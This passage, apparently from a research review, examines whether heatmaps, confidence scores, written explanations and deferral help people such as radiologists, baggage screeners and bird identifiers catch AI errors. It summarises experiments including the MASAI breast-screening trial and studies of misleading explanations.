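| Counts the shadow twice, full weight on the AI | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | 50% |
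| Counts the shadow twice, half weight on the AI (b = 0.5) | 0.25 × √4 = 0.5 | 33% |

The radiologist in the last row gives the AI too little weight and still moves too far towards it. Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself make its help harmful, because the radiologist would still move in the right direction, just not far enough. The AI's help can become harmful when the radiologist counts the same evidence twice.

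An explanation might help prevent that mistake, though the experiment didn't test this. If a heatmap showed that the model had relied on the shadow the radiologist had already noticed, the radiologist would have a reason to discount its output.

Agarwal and colleagues instead think that unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence correctly, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. Few should go to a radiologist with AI help. The exact division would depend on the model, and theirs was an academic one published in 2019.

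### Probabilities and explanations compared

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared the two kinds of help directly. They first gave 27 students visual puzzles with one panel of a pattern missing. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either a heatmap or text. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, the only step at which their confidence rose.

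Next, 100 other students, split into five groups of 20, solved the same kind of puzzle. One group worked without the AI, and the others saw its answer, either by itself or with a heatmap, a written explanation or a probability for each option. Another 80 students answered law-school admission questions with similar kinds of help. The researchers chose questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten.

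| | AI's right answers followed | AI's wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visual puzzles** | | | |
| Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Selective automation | 95.0% | 31.2% | 69.5% |
| **Law-school questions** | | | |
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

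On the visual puzzles, students shown probabilities corrected the most errors, but the differences among the groups that had help could all be due to chance. On the law-school questions, written explanations were clearly best. They helped students both to follow the AI's right answers and to correct its wrong ones, as supporters of explanations would predict. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal arguments, but that on a visual puzzle the reader has to translate them back into shapes. Hazard inspection is closer to the puzzles in that respect, though the students were looking for a missing panel, not a hazard.

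The researchers calculated the effect of "selective automation" from the answers of the 20 students who had seen probabilities, without recruiting new participants. They replaced a student's answer with the AI's wherever the probability of the AI's first choice was more than ten percentage points above that of its second. Accuracy rose by nine points, because the rule restored many right answers that students had rejected and overrode only a few of their corrections of the AI's mistakes. The probabilities were therefore more useful for deciding whose answer to accept than they had been to the students who read them. The result is promising, but it comes from 20 students and ten puzzles and needs a proper trial.

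### Graded warnings at a simulated checkpoint

Zhou tested confidence categories of the kind that In-Mind recommends. Each student screened 100 bags with plain alarms ("Danger" or "Safe") and another 100 with graded ones, which added "Warning" and "Possible safe". Three groups of six students worked with models that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time respectively, and the students knew their model's accuracy in advance. The software also drew a red box around any item it detected, so every student was shown where to look.

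With plain alarms, students' sensitivity (d′) was about 70% higher than the model's at the lowest level, 41% higher at the middle level and 11% higher at the top level, where students reached roughly 2.8. With graded alarms, students working with the best model averaged 1.87, below the 2.56 that the model scored alone. At the two lower levels, the difference between plain and graded alarms could be due to chance.

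The result is surprising because graded alarms include all the information in plain ones. A student who treated "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe", and followed every message, would have matched the model. Zhou suggests that when the model is nearly always right, the intermediate messages add little information but give people more chances to doubt correct advice.

With only six people per group, one unusual student can noticeably shift a group's average. The comparison between plain and graded alarms is more reliable because the same students used both. The comparison across levels of accuracy involves different students, so part of the pattern may reflect who was in each group. Zhou also recruited 21 students but analysed 18, and the paper accounts for only one of the missing three, who was excluded for being less accurate than the model. That exclusion is questionable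 because the experiment was meant to find out whether people do better or worse than the model, and it removes evidence that they do worse.

Graded alarms may still suit weaker models, as Zhou recommends, and professional screeners might learn to use them well. But the experiment gives designers a reason to test confidence displays as carefully as heatmaps.

### Letting the model decide the clear cases

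Deferral instead uses the confidence score to divide the images between the model and a person. The model classifies the images with high scores and passes the rest to the person. Software applies the score, so the person never has to weigh it.

Zhou's settings for the 90% model are one example. The first two columns of figures below give the expected messages for 100 bags, 30 of which hold a hazard. The last two apply the same rates to 10,000 bags, 1% of which hold a hazard.

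| Message | Hazard (of 30) | No hazard (of 70) | Hazard (of 100) | No hazard (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 24 | 3 | 80 | 424 |
| Warning | 3 | 4 | 10 | 566 |
| Possible safe | 2 | 7 | 7 | 990 |
| Safe | 1 | 56 | 3 | 7,920 |

Suppose the model handles the "Danger" and "Safe" bags and a screener handles the others. Out of 100 bags, the model handles 84 and makes four errors: three false alarms and one miss. The screener gets the other 16, on which the model alone would have made six errors. If the screener makes three, the total falls from ten to seven. Deferral therefore produces fewer errors than the model alone whenever the screener gets more than ten of those 16 bags right. That may be hard, because these bags are the hardest to search.

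At a prevalence of 1%, the screener would receive about 1,570 of the 10,000 bags. Inspecting them at nine seconds each would take about four hours, compared with 25 hours for all 10,000. About 17 of the 100 hazards would be in the screener's bags, or roughly one in every 90 bags. Three would be in bags that the model cleared and nobody looked at. An airport could reduce that number by narrowing the "Safe" category, but the screener would then have more bags to inspect.

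Zhou's students also tried a display that hid the bags the model had judged safe. Those with the 70% model considered it unacceptable, while those with the 90% model rated it highest of the three displays. Zhou did not compare accuracy between this display and the others, so the ratings show only that people may accept deferral when they believe the model is good.

### Dividing the work in breast screening

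The best evidence for dividing the work comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's national breast screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for almost 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in the programme. In the other group, an AI model gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

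The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Some of these are cancers the radiologists missed.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

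The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it succeeded, since the data rule out an increase of more than about 18%. The rise in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance, and Gommers and colleagues found it across age groups and levels of breast density. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, which implies that nearly nine in ten examinations had one reader instead of two.

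This arrangement was milder than deferral because a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. The model determined only how much human attention each one received.

The trial also doesn't isolate the effect of the sorting, because the radiologists could see the risk score for every examination, and the software marked suspicious spots on the images of those that scored 8 to 10. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* describes an earlier version of the software, which scored each suspicious region from 1 to 100, marked those above a threshold that the clinic could set, and based the examination's score on the most suspicious region.

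The marks show location and give no reason for the score. Sorting, scores and marks may all have contributed to the higher sensitivity, and the trial had no groups that would separate their effects. It does show that a large screening programme can get better results with much less reading and no explanation beyond marks and numbers. It is unknown whether explanations would have improved the results further.

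### Confident mistakes

Any system that sorts images by confidence depends on the model reporting low confidence when it is wrong, but models often report high confidence in wrong answers. On the law-school questions in Cohen and colleagues' study, the AI frequently gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, which may be one reason probabilities helped so little there.

Confidence scores can be especially misleading for unfamiliar images. Many image classifiers calculate their probabilities with a function called softmax, which divides 100% among the categories the model knows. A weapon unlike anything in the training images has no category of its own, so softmax still divides the full 100% among the known categories and may give most of it to "harmless". The score would then look the same as one for an ordinary umbrella, and under deferral the software would clear the bag without showing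 it to anyone.

An AI's stated confidence can also mislead when only the prevalence of hazards changes. Like a plain alarm, the same "Danger" message would be right far less often where hazards are rare than in Zhou's simulation. Engineers can correct for this if they know the real prevalence, but nobody knows it precisely at a checkpoint.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that the version of the breast-screening software used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% but left the second almost unchanged, at 44.5%. Some interval cancers would have been invisible on the earlier mammogram, so a low score was not always a mistake. But help would be most valuable for the cancers that radiologists miss, and for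 more than half of the interval cancers the score gave no reason for a second reading.

These weaknesses alone are not a reason to prefer heatmaps. In Chapagai and colleagues' chest X-ray tests, the model's confidence was still a better guide to false alarms than the heatmap measure. An explanation would be worth adding only if it revealed errors that the score misses.

### Answering for the decision

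A person who takes responsibility for a decision may need reasons for it, even if those reasons don't make the decision more accurate. A radiologist who calls a woman back for a biopsy has to tell her what the mammogram shows, and can't do that with only a risk score of 10. Laws that require human oversight add to the pressure to provide explanations.

The radiologist can often supply the reasons. Once a mark draws attention to a cluster of white specks, the radiologist can describe the specks and say why they look suspicious, without knowing why the model marked them. But if the radiologist sees nothing wrong at the marked spot, they must either order a biopsy they can't justify or dismiss an alarm from a model that may be more accurate than they are. An explanation would be most useful then, provided it gave the model's real reason.

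Dividing the work raises a different problem of responsibility. If software clears a bag and no screener sees it, no individual judged it safe, and the airport is responsible for the threshold it chose. Under Agarwal and colleagues' proposal, a radiologist working without the AI's prediction might miss a tumour that the hospital's software had rated as possible. The hospital could reply that showing such predictions makes radiologists less accurate on average, but that would be hard to explain to the patient.

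## Whether an explanation reveals that the model is wrong

An explanation can help an inspector catch a model's mistakes only if explanations tend to look worse when the model is wrong. If they look just as good either way, a bad-looking one is no reason to reject the answer. People who expect explanations to inform inspectors usually assume this difference exists, while those who expect explanations to persuade inspectors doubt that it exists or that inspectors notice it. Researchers can measure the difference and use simple arithmetic to work out how large it must be to help.

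### How much worse the explanation has to look

Suppose a model gives yes-or-no answers and is right on 70 of 100 images. Its explanations look good for 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Good explanations then accompany 56 right answers and 12 wrong ones, while bad explanations accompany 14 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, here amounts to dividing these counts:

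P(right | good explanation) = 56 / (56 + 12) ≈ 82%

P(right | bad explanation) = 14 / (14 + 18) ≈ 44%

An inspector who accepts the answers with good explanations and overrules those with bad ones makes 56 + 18 = 74 correct decisions, four more than by always following the model. But the benefit disappears if slightly more of the wrong answers look good:

| | 40% of wrong answers look good | 60% of wrong answers look good |
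|---|---|---|
| Chance the model is right, good explanation | 82% | 76% |
| Chance the model is right, bad explanation | 44% | 54% |
| Accuracy if the inspector overrules on every bad explanation | 74% | 68% |

In the right-hand column, a bad explanation is some evidence against the model, but the answer is still more likely to be right than wrong. The explanation should therefore not change any decision, and an inspector who overrules the model because of it does worse than the model.

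Suppose an inspector accepts the model's answer when its explanation is good and overrules it when the explanation is bad. The inspector is then correct whenever a right answer has a good explanation or a wrong answer has a bad one. The inspector beats the model only if this happens on more images than the model gets right, which is much harder when the model is accurate. If a model is right on 95 of 100 images and 20% of its right answers have bad explanations, the inspector would overrule 19 right answers and at most five wrong ones, so at least about four in five overrulings would be mistakes.

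Misses and false alarms count equally in these figures. A screener who considers a missed bomb far worse than a wasted search should search a bag on much weaker suspicion, so a weaker signal could change whether they search it.

The figures also leave out the inspector's own reading of the image. Suppose the inspector is right on 65% of images, whether or not the model is right, and disagrees with the model about this one. The odds that the model is right are then (70/30) × (35/65), or about 1.26, which is a 56% chance, so the inspector should still accept the model's answer. But a bad explanation, even of the less informative kind in the right-hand column, halves those odds and lowers the chance to 39%, so the inspector should overrule the model. An inspector who overrules the model only when they disagree with it and the explanation looks bad would be right on about 73% of images, more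 than either the model or the inspector alone.

That calculation assumes that the inspector learns something from the explanation that they did not get from their own reading. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an ideal reader never would. Software computes an explanation from the image and the model's prediction, so someone who has both and can extract all the information they contain about the right answer gains nothing from it. Explanations can help only because real inspectors overlook things or misjudge what they see. By the same reasoning, an ideal reader who sees everything the model sees would not need the prediction either.

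### Good and bad explanations of chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of this idea in medical imaging. Its participants were 85 doctors and medical students, mainly in Britain and Romania, who all had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 with the model's advice alone, 20 with the advice and a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with the advice and a written rationale, and 20 with all three.

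The advice named one possible finding, such as pneumonia, and participants rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. They also saw some context about the patient. The researchers chose the images so that the advice was right 70% of the time. They told participants that each condition used a different AI model, although the same image classifier produced all the advice.

Three experienced radiologists judged whether each suggested finding was present. They also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for correctness, meaning how much of its information was medically accurate. This differs from how faithfully the explanation reflects the model's computation. An explanation of wrong advice can still score well. If the model wrongly suggests pneumonia, its heatmap may highlight a real cloudy patch that would be relevant to pneumonia.

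Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median rating, which gives four cases:

| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Model wrong** | Revealing | Misleading |
| **Model right** | Confusing | Convincing |

In one example of a revealing explanation, the model wrongly suggests atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and its poor explanation helps clinicians notice the error. In a misleading case, the model wrongly suggests bleeding in the lung's air sacs, but radiologists rated its explanation highly. When the model is right, a confusing explanation makes people doubt the answer, and a convincing one helps them accept it. Most of the wrong advice in the Johns Hopkins experiment probably came with misleading explanations, because radiologists had drawn them.

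Averaged over all the images, the four conditions did not differ significantly in accuracy. The differences appeared once the researchers separated the cases:

| Comparison | Images | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Written rationale against heatmap | Model wrong | −6.2 points |
| Written rationale against both together | Model wrong | −7.3 points |
| Heatmap against no explanation | Explanation quality and model correctness disagree | −4.9 points |
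| Both together against no explanation | Explanation quality and model correctness disagree | −3.9 points |
| Both together against no explanation | Explanation quality and model correctness agree | +6.3 points |

Chance could more easily explain the 3.9-point loss than the other differences. Some of the other differences also lost statistical significance when the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, but the benefit of combining heatmaps and text when quality and correctness agreed remained significant.

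Written rationales alone mostly persuaded participants to agree with the model. When the advice was wrong but the rationale was relatively correct, participants were about ten percentage points more likely to agree with the model than with no explanation. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, they followed the advice more often with a rationale than with a heatmap. So the quality of the text affected their decisions less than the quality of a heatmap did.

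Participants nevertheless preferred written rationales. On average, they ranked them first, followed by rationales combined with heatmaps, no explanation, and then heatmaps alone. They also estimated that the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with rationales. A hospital that let its staff choose would probably get rationales alone, which led to the worst results when the model was wrong.

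There is some evidence that people used bad heatmaps as a warning that the model was wrong. When participants correctly rejected the model's advice, they rated less correct heatmaps as more useful. This pattern didn't appear with rationales, or with heatmaps and text together. However, the ratings don't establish what caused participants' decisions.

The explanations' usefulness in a hospital would depend on how often each of the four cases occurs there, so Kayser and colleagues' averages do not measure it. The researchers picked 80 X-rays from 160 partly to spread the correctness ratings as evenly as possible, so the mix of cases would be different in ordinary use. Even with this selection, explanations of wrong advice had much lower ratings than explanations of right advice.

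The results allow a rough estimate of how often an explanation's quality must agree with the model's correctness for the explanation to help. When they agreed, heatmap and text together were 4.5 points better than the heatmap alone, so the heatmap alone was only about 1.8 points better than no explanation. When they disagreed, the heatmap alone led to a loss of 4.9 points, so it would need agreement on about 73% of images to break even. Heatmap and text together would need agreement on only about 38%, or 48% if their gain over no explanation was 4.3 points, a smaller figure that the paper gives in another passage. All these percentages are very uncertain, but they suggest that a heatmap alone helps only if quality and correctness agree on most images.

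The study also tested only one kind of model error, false alarms, because the advice always proposed a finding. Participants never had to use an explanation to discover something the model had missed.

### Wrong explanations of right answers

A bad explanation does the most harm when the model is right, because it can make someone reject good advice. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) studied this with 136 people who identified birds in photographs. A short test divided them into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Each participant identified 12 birds alone, then saw the model's answer with an explanation and could revise their own answer.

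Some participants saw a written description of the bird's features, and others saw the three training images that the model represented most similarly to the photograph. The researchers counted a description as correct if it matched the species the model had named, and a set of images as correct if all three showed that species. An explanation could therefore count as correct even when the model had named the wrong species.

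Non-experts who saw examples were 49.3% accurate when the explanations were correct and 36.7% accurate when they were incorrect. For those who saw descriptions, the figures were 48.8% and 42.9%. The model was right on half the birds, so even with correct explanations, non-experts did only about as well as if they had copied its answers. Experts did better than the model whether they saw examples or descriptions, even when the explanations were incorrect.

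The example images show most clearly how people responded:

| | Examples match the model's answer | Examples don't match |
|---|---|---|
| Experts switched to the model's right answer | 56% | 40% |
| Experts kept their right answer when the model was wrong | 29% | 57% |
| Non-experts switched to the model's right answer | 91% | 65% |
| Non-experts kept their right answer when the model was wrong | 4% | 6% |

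Matching examples made experts more likely to follow the model whether it was right or wrong, although chance could more easily explain the difference in the first row. Mismatched examples led experts to keep about twice as many of their own right answers. Non-experts also hesitated when the examples didn't match, but when the model was wrong, they still almost always gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one.

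The experts may have improved partly because mismatched examples could give them the right answer as well as a reason to doubt the model. In one case, the model identified a bird as an orange-crowned warbler, but all three of its examples were Tennessee warblers, the correct species.

Whether the experts were wise to use mismatches as a warning depends on the model. Morrison and colleagues gave everyone three birds for each combination of right or wrong answer and correct or incorrect explanation, so mismatches were as common with right answers as with wrong ones. Someone who knew this would have ignored mismatches. Treating them as a warning would improve accuracy with a model whose examples mismatch mainly when it is wrong. The experiment shows that experts respond to this kind of signal, but not how often real models provide one.

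Assertive wording made no measurable difference to how much people relied on the model, which wrote either that a bird was "definitely" a certain species or that it "might be".

Related experiments also found that incorrect explanations of correct answers do harm. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, asked 160 people to classify buildings by architectural style. Participants worked alone, with a model's advice, with advice and correct explanations, or with advice and incorrect explanations. When correct advice came with incorrect explanations, people did worse both with the model's help and afterwards without it. They had apparently learned the wrong rules. This would matter for trainee inspectors, who might learn what a defect looks like from a model's explanations.

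*Explanations Considered Harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which misleading explanations led people astray even though the advice was correct. Participants did not check the advice for themselves. The researchers call this the "XAI halo effect".

These results come from different tasks, so they support the general finding more than any particular number. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues) appears to analyse the same participants as the bird study, so it is not an independent replication.

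### Whether people notice the right signs

An inspector may miss signs in an explanation that the model is wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports that two of the best signs of a correct answer were whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question and whether its reasoning was coherent. People instead relied on surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations. The task involved no hazard images, but an inspector could make a similar mistake by trusting a heatmap for its sharp edges.

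*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, compared several ways of presenting AI advice, some with written explanations. The advice was right 75% of the time. The presentation changed how often people followed the advice but not how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. When people overruled the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Overruling at random would have introduced three errors for each one corrected, so people may have been only a little better than chance at choosing when to overrule.

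As early as 2020, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich) found that people could partly tell when an AI was right, and that explanations did not significantly change this ability.

In the University of Michigan experiment, the biased models' heatmaps were revealing in Kayser and colleagues' sense, but they barely reduced the harm from the biased predictions.

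### Scoring explanations automatically

Software could look for these signs and show the result to the inspector. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, developed two scores for the written explanations of vision-language models:

visual fidelity = details confirmed in the image / details checked

contrastiveness = support for the model's answer / total support for all possible answers

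To assess visual fidelity, an AI model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the image and answers them. To assess contrastiveness, software removes the possible answers from the explanation and estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each answer.

In one example, a model answers "noon" for a photograph taken in the afternoon, and its explanation cites a clock and shadows that suggest the sun is at its highest. Only half of the details in the explanation match the photograph, so visual fidelity is 0.50. The text supports "noon" with a strength of 0.98 but also supports "afternoon" with 0.72, so contrastiveness is only 0.57. Multiplying the two gives an overall score of about 0.29. The same explanation scored 0.88 on an earlier measure of whether an explanation agrees with common sense.

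He and colleagues then measured what they call discriminability, the average score for explanations of right answers minus the average for explanations of wrong ones. Across three models and three sets of questions, discriminability was only 0.011 for the common-sense score, so a reader could tell almost nothing about whether an answer was right from how sensible its explanation sounded. Discriminability was higher for the combined score, at 0.161, but varied widely. It averaged 0.301 on questions about everyday photographs and 0.056 on questions about photographs taken by blind people, where it was negative for one model.

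When people saw the combined score beside the explanation, they became 11.1 percentage points more accurate at judging whether the model was right, and they believed its wrong answers less often. However, they could not see the photographs. An inspector who can check directly whether an object has a barrel and a trigger guard might gain less from the score. An ambiguous shape may also mislead both the model being checked and the model that checks the details.

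### What to measure before deployment

An airport, factory or hospital can test whether its own model's explanations give errors away before anyone relies on them. It needs images with known answers and a group of inspectors like those who will use the system. The test has three steps:

1. The inspectors judge each image alone and record their answers.
2. They see the model's answer, its confidence and the explanation, and rate the explanation as good or bad without learning whether the model is right.
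3. An analyst compares the share of good ratings among the model's right answers with the share among its wrong ones.

The analyst can combine the two shares with the model's accuracy in the updating calculation to see whether a bad explanation should ever change a decision. Alarms and all-clears need separate calculations, because a heatmap that helps identify false alarms may not help identify misses.

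An inspector's rating of an explanation may only repeat the inspector's own diagnosis. In Kayser and colleagues' study, the same radiologists judged the findings and rated the explanations. A radiologist who sees no pneumonia may give a low rating to any heatmap offered as evidence of it. This could explain some of the strong link between ratings and correctness, and a radiologist who has already spotted the error doesn't need a bad heatmap to reveal it. The analyst should therefore check whether ratings still differ between the model's right and wrong answers, separately for images on which inspectors disagreed with the model and images on which they agreed. The images on which they agreed include the errors that the inspector and the model share, which are the hardest to catch.

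The comparison should also be among images with similar confidence scores. If explanations look bad only when the model's confidence is already low, the score alone would be enough. Chapagai and colleagues ran a simple version of this measurement on chest X-rays, with software in place of inspectors, and confidence was a better guide than the explanations.

A faithfulness test can't show whether an explanation reveals the model's errors, because even a faithful heatmap can look right when the model is wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that earlier work had not established whether gradual improvements in how accurately explanations reflect a model help people understand its decisions.

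The test requires many wrong answers from the model. With 100 of them, an observed share of 40% is accurate to within about ten points, which is barely enough to distinguish the two columns of the updating example. A model that errs on 5% of images would have to inspect about 2,000 images to make 100 errors. The Siemens and chest X-ray experiments had five errors each, far too few to measure how their heatmaps looked when the model was wrong.

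Guo and colleagues recommend starting even earlier, by estimating how much anyone could gain from the information in the images. In their chest X-ray example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering a biopsy earns 1 point if the disease is present and 0 if it is not, and not ordering one earns 0.5 either way. Someone who made ideal use of the patient's data would score about 0.12 points more per patient than someone who knew only how common the disease was, an improvement of roughly 25%. If the improvement were close to zero, no explanation could help much.

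The next step is to estimate how much of the possible gain doctors already achieve without explanations, and the last is an experiment that compares decisions with and without them. The experiment is necessary even when ratings of the explanations distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones, because inspectors who can rate explanations carefully in a test may not do so in a nine-second inspection. If decisions don't improve despite such ratings, training or a better display might help. But if the ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the explanations give inspectors no sign of the errors to learn from.

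## Whether heatmaps explain or merely point, and what happens to missed hazards

A heatmap shows an inspector both where to look and what the model's output depended on, but few experiments test the two effects separately. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, for example, the comparison group saw a score with no location, so the heatmaps may have helped only by showing inspectors where to look. If so, a plain box around the same area would have worked just as well.

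Pointing and explaining both usually start from something the model has found, so they help inspectors most with the model's alarms. However, the model's most dangerous errors are usually the hazards it misses.

### The missing control

Researchers could test whether heatmaps explain or merely point by giving three groups the same images and the same scores. One group would see nothing else, another would also see a box around the brightest region of the heatmap, and the third would also see the heatmap itself. If the box group did as well as the heatmap group, and both did better than the score-only group, location would account for the gain. If the heatmap group did best, something about the heatmap other than the location it marks must have helped.

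Any benefit the heatmap has over the box might come only from its scientific look. To test this, a fourth group could be shown a smooth coloured patch centred on the same spot, which resembles a heatmap but carries no more information than the box. The experiment would also need far more model errors than the five that the Siemens workers and the radiologists each saw.

Neither experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* included a group that saw boxes, but the results don't fit very well with the idea that heatmaps merely point to hazards. If heatmaps had guided radiologists to lesions they would otherwise have overlooked, the heatmap group should have found more lesions, but both groups found the same share. At Siemens, much of the gain came on good boards that the model had passed. Boxes would leave those boards blank, whereas the anomaly heatmap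 covered every component. This extra information is still about places rather than reasons.

A study of radiologists that did vary the location display found no clear benefit from it. Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces*, had ten radiologists look for lung nodules and masses on 140 chest X-rays, 81 of which showed one. They compared readings without AI with readings that used three versions of a commercial system's output. Performance is on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

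| What the AI showed | Performance | Difference from no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.82 | – |
| Text | 0.87 | Unlikely to be chance |
| Text and confidence score | 0.77 | Could easily be chance |
| Text, confidence score and marks on the image | 0.80 | Could easily be chance |

A version with no marks on the image produced the best results, and adding image marks to the text and score raised performance by only 0.03. Yet eight of the ten radiologists preferred the version with marks.

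This doesn't show that locations are useless. The radiologists had only 25 seconds per X-ray, which Tang and colleagues say may have made the fuller displays harder to use. The results for those displays were also imprecise. The fall of 0.05 with the confidence score could easily be due to chance, unlike the rise of 0.05 with text alone.

Where a box does help, one reason may be that people can check what is inside it. Chavaillaz and colleagues gave 120 psychology students greyscale X-ray images of bags and a simulated detector that framed suspected guns and knives. The detector's false alarms framed objects that resembled weapons, such as a gun-like part of a roller, for half the students, and objects that did not, such as a plastic box, for the other half.

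Students whose detector made implausible mistakes had an average d′ of 2.57, compared with 2.14 for students whose detector made plausible ones. They also followed fewer of its alarms, 70% compared with 79%. The paper's abstract reverses these effects, but the reported figures are clear. Although the frames gave no reasons, they apparently let students reject some false alarms at a glance, because a plastic box is easy to tell from a gun.

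An explanation adds little in such a case. People need more help with false alarms on objects that look like weapons, but a faithful heatmap would probably highlight the same gun-like shape that triggered the alarm. Chavaillaz and colleagues note that a more capable detector may make more plausible mistakes, which screeners find harder to reject.

### Heatmaps against similar cases

*Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared heatmaps with an explanation that doesn't mark the image. American adults recruited online screened 39 X-ray images of bags for items such as guns, knives and scissors. A simulated AI was right on the first 12 bags, wrong on the next three and right on the last 24. The three errors were all false alarms for about half the participants and all misses for the rest.

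When the AI reported an item, one group of participants saw a heatmap of the bag, another saw two similar items of the same type from the AI's training images, and a third saw no explanation. When the AI cleared a bag, the two explanation groups saw only a sentence, which in the heatmap group said that the AI had found no features of a prohibited item. Wang and colleagues used a sentence because neither a heatmap nor a pair of similar bags would make clear why the AI had found nothing. The heatmap might highlight an empty area, and the similar bags might contain only harmless things.

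Participants recorded whether they agreed with the AI. They could then open the bag to learn the correct answer, but had to wait ten seconds before the next bag. They earned 15 cents for each correct answer and had 30 minutes in all. Some saw an explanation for every bag, some only for difficult bags, and some only when they asked for one.

The analysis covered 280 people, after Wang and colleagues excluded one participant who had agreed with the AI on all three errors. The exclusion is questionable because the experiment was partly about such over-reliance, but one person can't have changed the results much.

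When the AI was wrong, participants shown heatmaps had about 70% lower odds of agreeing with it than those shown similar cases, and about four times the odds of a correct final answer (plausible range just under two to nine). When the AI was right, the two groups were about equally accurate. Wang and colleagues suggest that heatmaps let people see that the AI had picked out the wrong thing, while similar cases gave them false confidence. If the AI mistook a harmless object for a knife, for example, a participant shown similar cases would see two real knives and nothing to suggest what else the object might be.

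The comparison with no explanation is less encouraging. It included 121 people, about 40 in each group, who saw explanations either for every bag or for none. Across all 39 bags, people with heatmaps agreed with the AI about as often as people without explanations, while people with similar cases agreed more often than either. Accuracy did not differ reliably among the three groups. The heatmaps may therefore have looked good mainly because the similar cases were persuasive. But with so few people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real benefit.

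The design also makes the main result harder to interpret. For about half the participants, the AI's only errors were misses, which came with no heatmap or similar cases. All the errors were on easy bags, so participants who got explanations only for difficult bags saw none for the errors. That means only about a third of the people in the explanation groups could have seen a picture explaining a wrong alarm, and some of them had to ask for it. The main comparison combines everyone in those groups. The effect may have been very large in that third, or people may have carried over habits from earlier bags.

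Even if the heatmaps did help participants spot the false alarms, they may have done so just by showing them where to look. If an AI reports a knife and marks a spot, the participant can look there and see that there is no knife. Wang and colleagues suggest that heatmaps suit baggage screening because the screener has to locate an object among clutter. A box around the spot might have worked equally well, but the experiment did not compare the two.

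Participants reacted differently to misses, the more dangerous kind of error. They agreed with the AI about equally often on both kinds of error, so they did notice the misses. But compared with those who saw false alarms, participants who saw misses were much less likely to open the bag or ask for an explanation. Afterwards, they also agreed with the AI slightly more often and rated it as less harmful and as having more integrity.

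Wang and colleagues suggest that pictures made false alarms more concrete, while the sentence shown with a miss gave participants no new information. An alarm also requires some response, unlike an all-clear. The contrast between false alarms and misses would probably be greater at an airport, because screeners would not notice most misses. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose errors that were easy to see, and people in their pilot study judged about 91% of bags correctly without the AI.

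### Frames at the checkpoint

Airports already use explosives detection systems that draw a red frame around any area of an X-ray image that might contain explosive material, but don't explain why they flagged it. In some countries, the screener then examines the image on screen and decides whether the alarm is right.

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested such frames with professional screeners and analyzed the results of 98 of them. Each screener inspected 384 images, with up to 15 seconds per image. In 48 of the images, a bomb, gun or knife was hidden inside a laptop or another electrical device. One group saw the devices in trays, without frames. The other two groups were shown frames, one with the devices in trays and the other with the devices inside packed bags. The simulated system framed 12 of the 16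 bombs and about 9% of the images without a bomb.

Frames helped screeners find more bombs in trays but nearly doubled the false-alarm rate. Screeners with frames found fewer bombs in packed bags than in trays.

| | Devices in trays | Devices in packed bags |
|---|---|---|
| Framed bombs reported | 58% | 46% |
| Unframed bombs reported | 40% | 18% |
| Harmless images with a frame reported | 13% | 8% |

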